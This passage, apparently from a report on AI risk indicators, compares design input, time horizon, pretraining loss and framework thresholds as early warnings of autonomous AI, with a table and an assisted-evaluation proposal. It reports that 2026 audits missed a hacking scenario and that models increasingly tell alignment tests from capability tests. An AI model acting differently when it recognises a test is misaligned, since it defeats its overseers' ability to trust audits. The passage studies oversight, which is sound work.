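The 2026 incidents exposed another weakness. Anthropic tests every model before release, but its audits gave no warning because it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. These audits may also become less reliable, because models can sometimes recognise tests. METR's *Notes* summarise a November 2026 study that compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models could increasingly tell which kind they were facing.

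The newest proposal would connect thresholds to pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that no company cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches an agreed milestone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed perplexity as one of several such metrics. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures, but emphasised that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica summarises the concern that a limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

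Outsiders would also need to check the figures, but little of the evidence may become public, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of its research show. METR had access to the redacted evidence and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### The four compared

| Condition | Design input | Time horizon | Pretraining loss | Framework thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
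| Moves first | Yes, but by anywhere from three to nine years | Yes, over several years | Changed sharply only in 2026 | Depends on how early companies test |
| Causally linked | Only where skills transfer between tasks | Yes, through ability | Yes, but less directly | Yes, through the abilities chosen |
| Misses little | Leaves out disposition and permission | Leaves out disposition and permission | Also leaves out reinforcement learning | Misses situations nobody tests |
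| Few false alarms | No, it has fallen for over a decade | Better, because its level is meaningful | Unclear, since 2026 may be a catch-up | Too few cases to tell |
| Resists gaming | Poorly, since companies can relabel work | Fairly well while some tasks stay secret | Poorly once it becomes a limit | Depends on outside checks |
| Usable threshold | None proposed | Possible, but unreliable above 16 hours | Proposed in 2026 | Yes |

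Design input is the weakest of these indicators overall. The time horizon and framework thresholds are better warnings of acting autonomy, but even they reveal little about what a model is willing to do or what people have allowed it to do. Chan and colleagues take a similar view of measuring AI research. They treat ability tests as leading indicators but hold that no single metric is enough. They would be especially concerned if companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions while people also found more defects in its work.

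### What design input could add

A time horizon measures what a model can do after METR has chosen and adjusted a scaffold for it, but not how much work it would take someone else to apply that ability to a new job. Suppose two models both have a horizon of 12 hours, but a company needs 200 hours of design work to build an agent for each kind of job with the first and 15 minutes with the second. Building agents for 50 kinds of job would take 10,000 hours with the first model and 12.5 hours with the second. The second could be in use across the company within days, before anyone has studied how it behaves in most of those jobs.

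Design input could therefore help predict how fast an ability will spread once it exists, which affects how much oversight people need and how soon. It would be most informative for a short list of risky tasks, such as running a training experiment or managing a company's servers, because a fall in the hours needed to build a Go program does not affect the need for oversight.

Evaluators could measure design input per task with little extra effort. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a task alone. If it fails, a person gives it approvals, then feedback, then more active help, until it reaches the required score. The amount of help it needs determines the autonomy level it is assigned. Evaluators could also log the hours of design work done before the first attempt and the permissions the agent had. The test would then give separate measures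 of how much people had to build, direct and allow.
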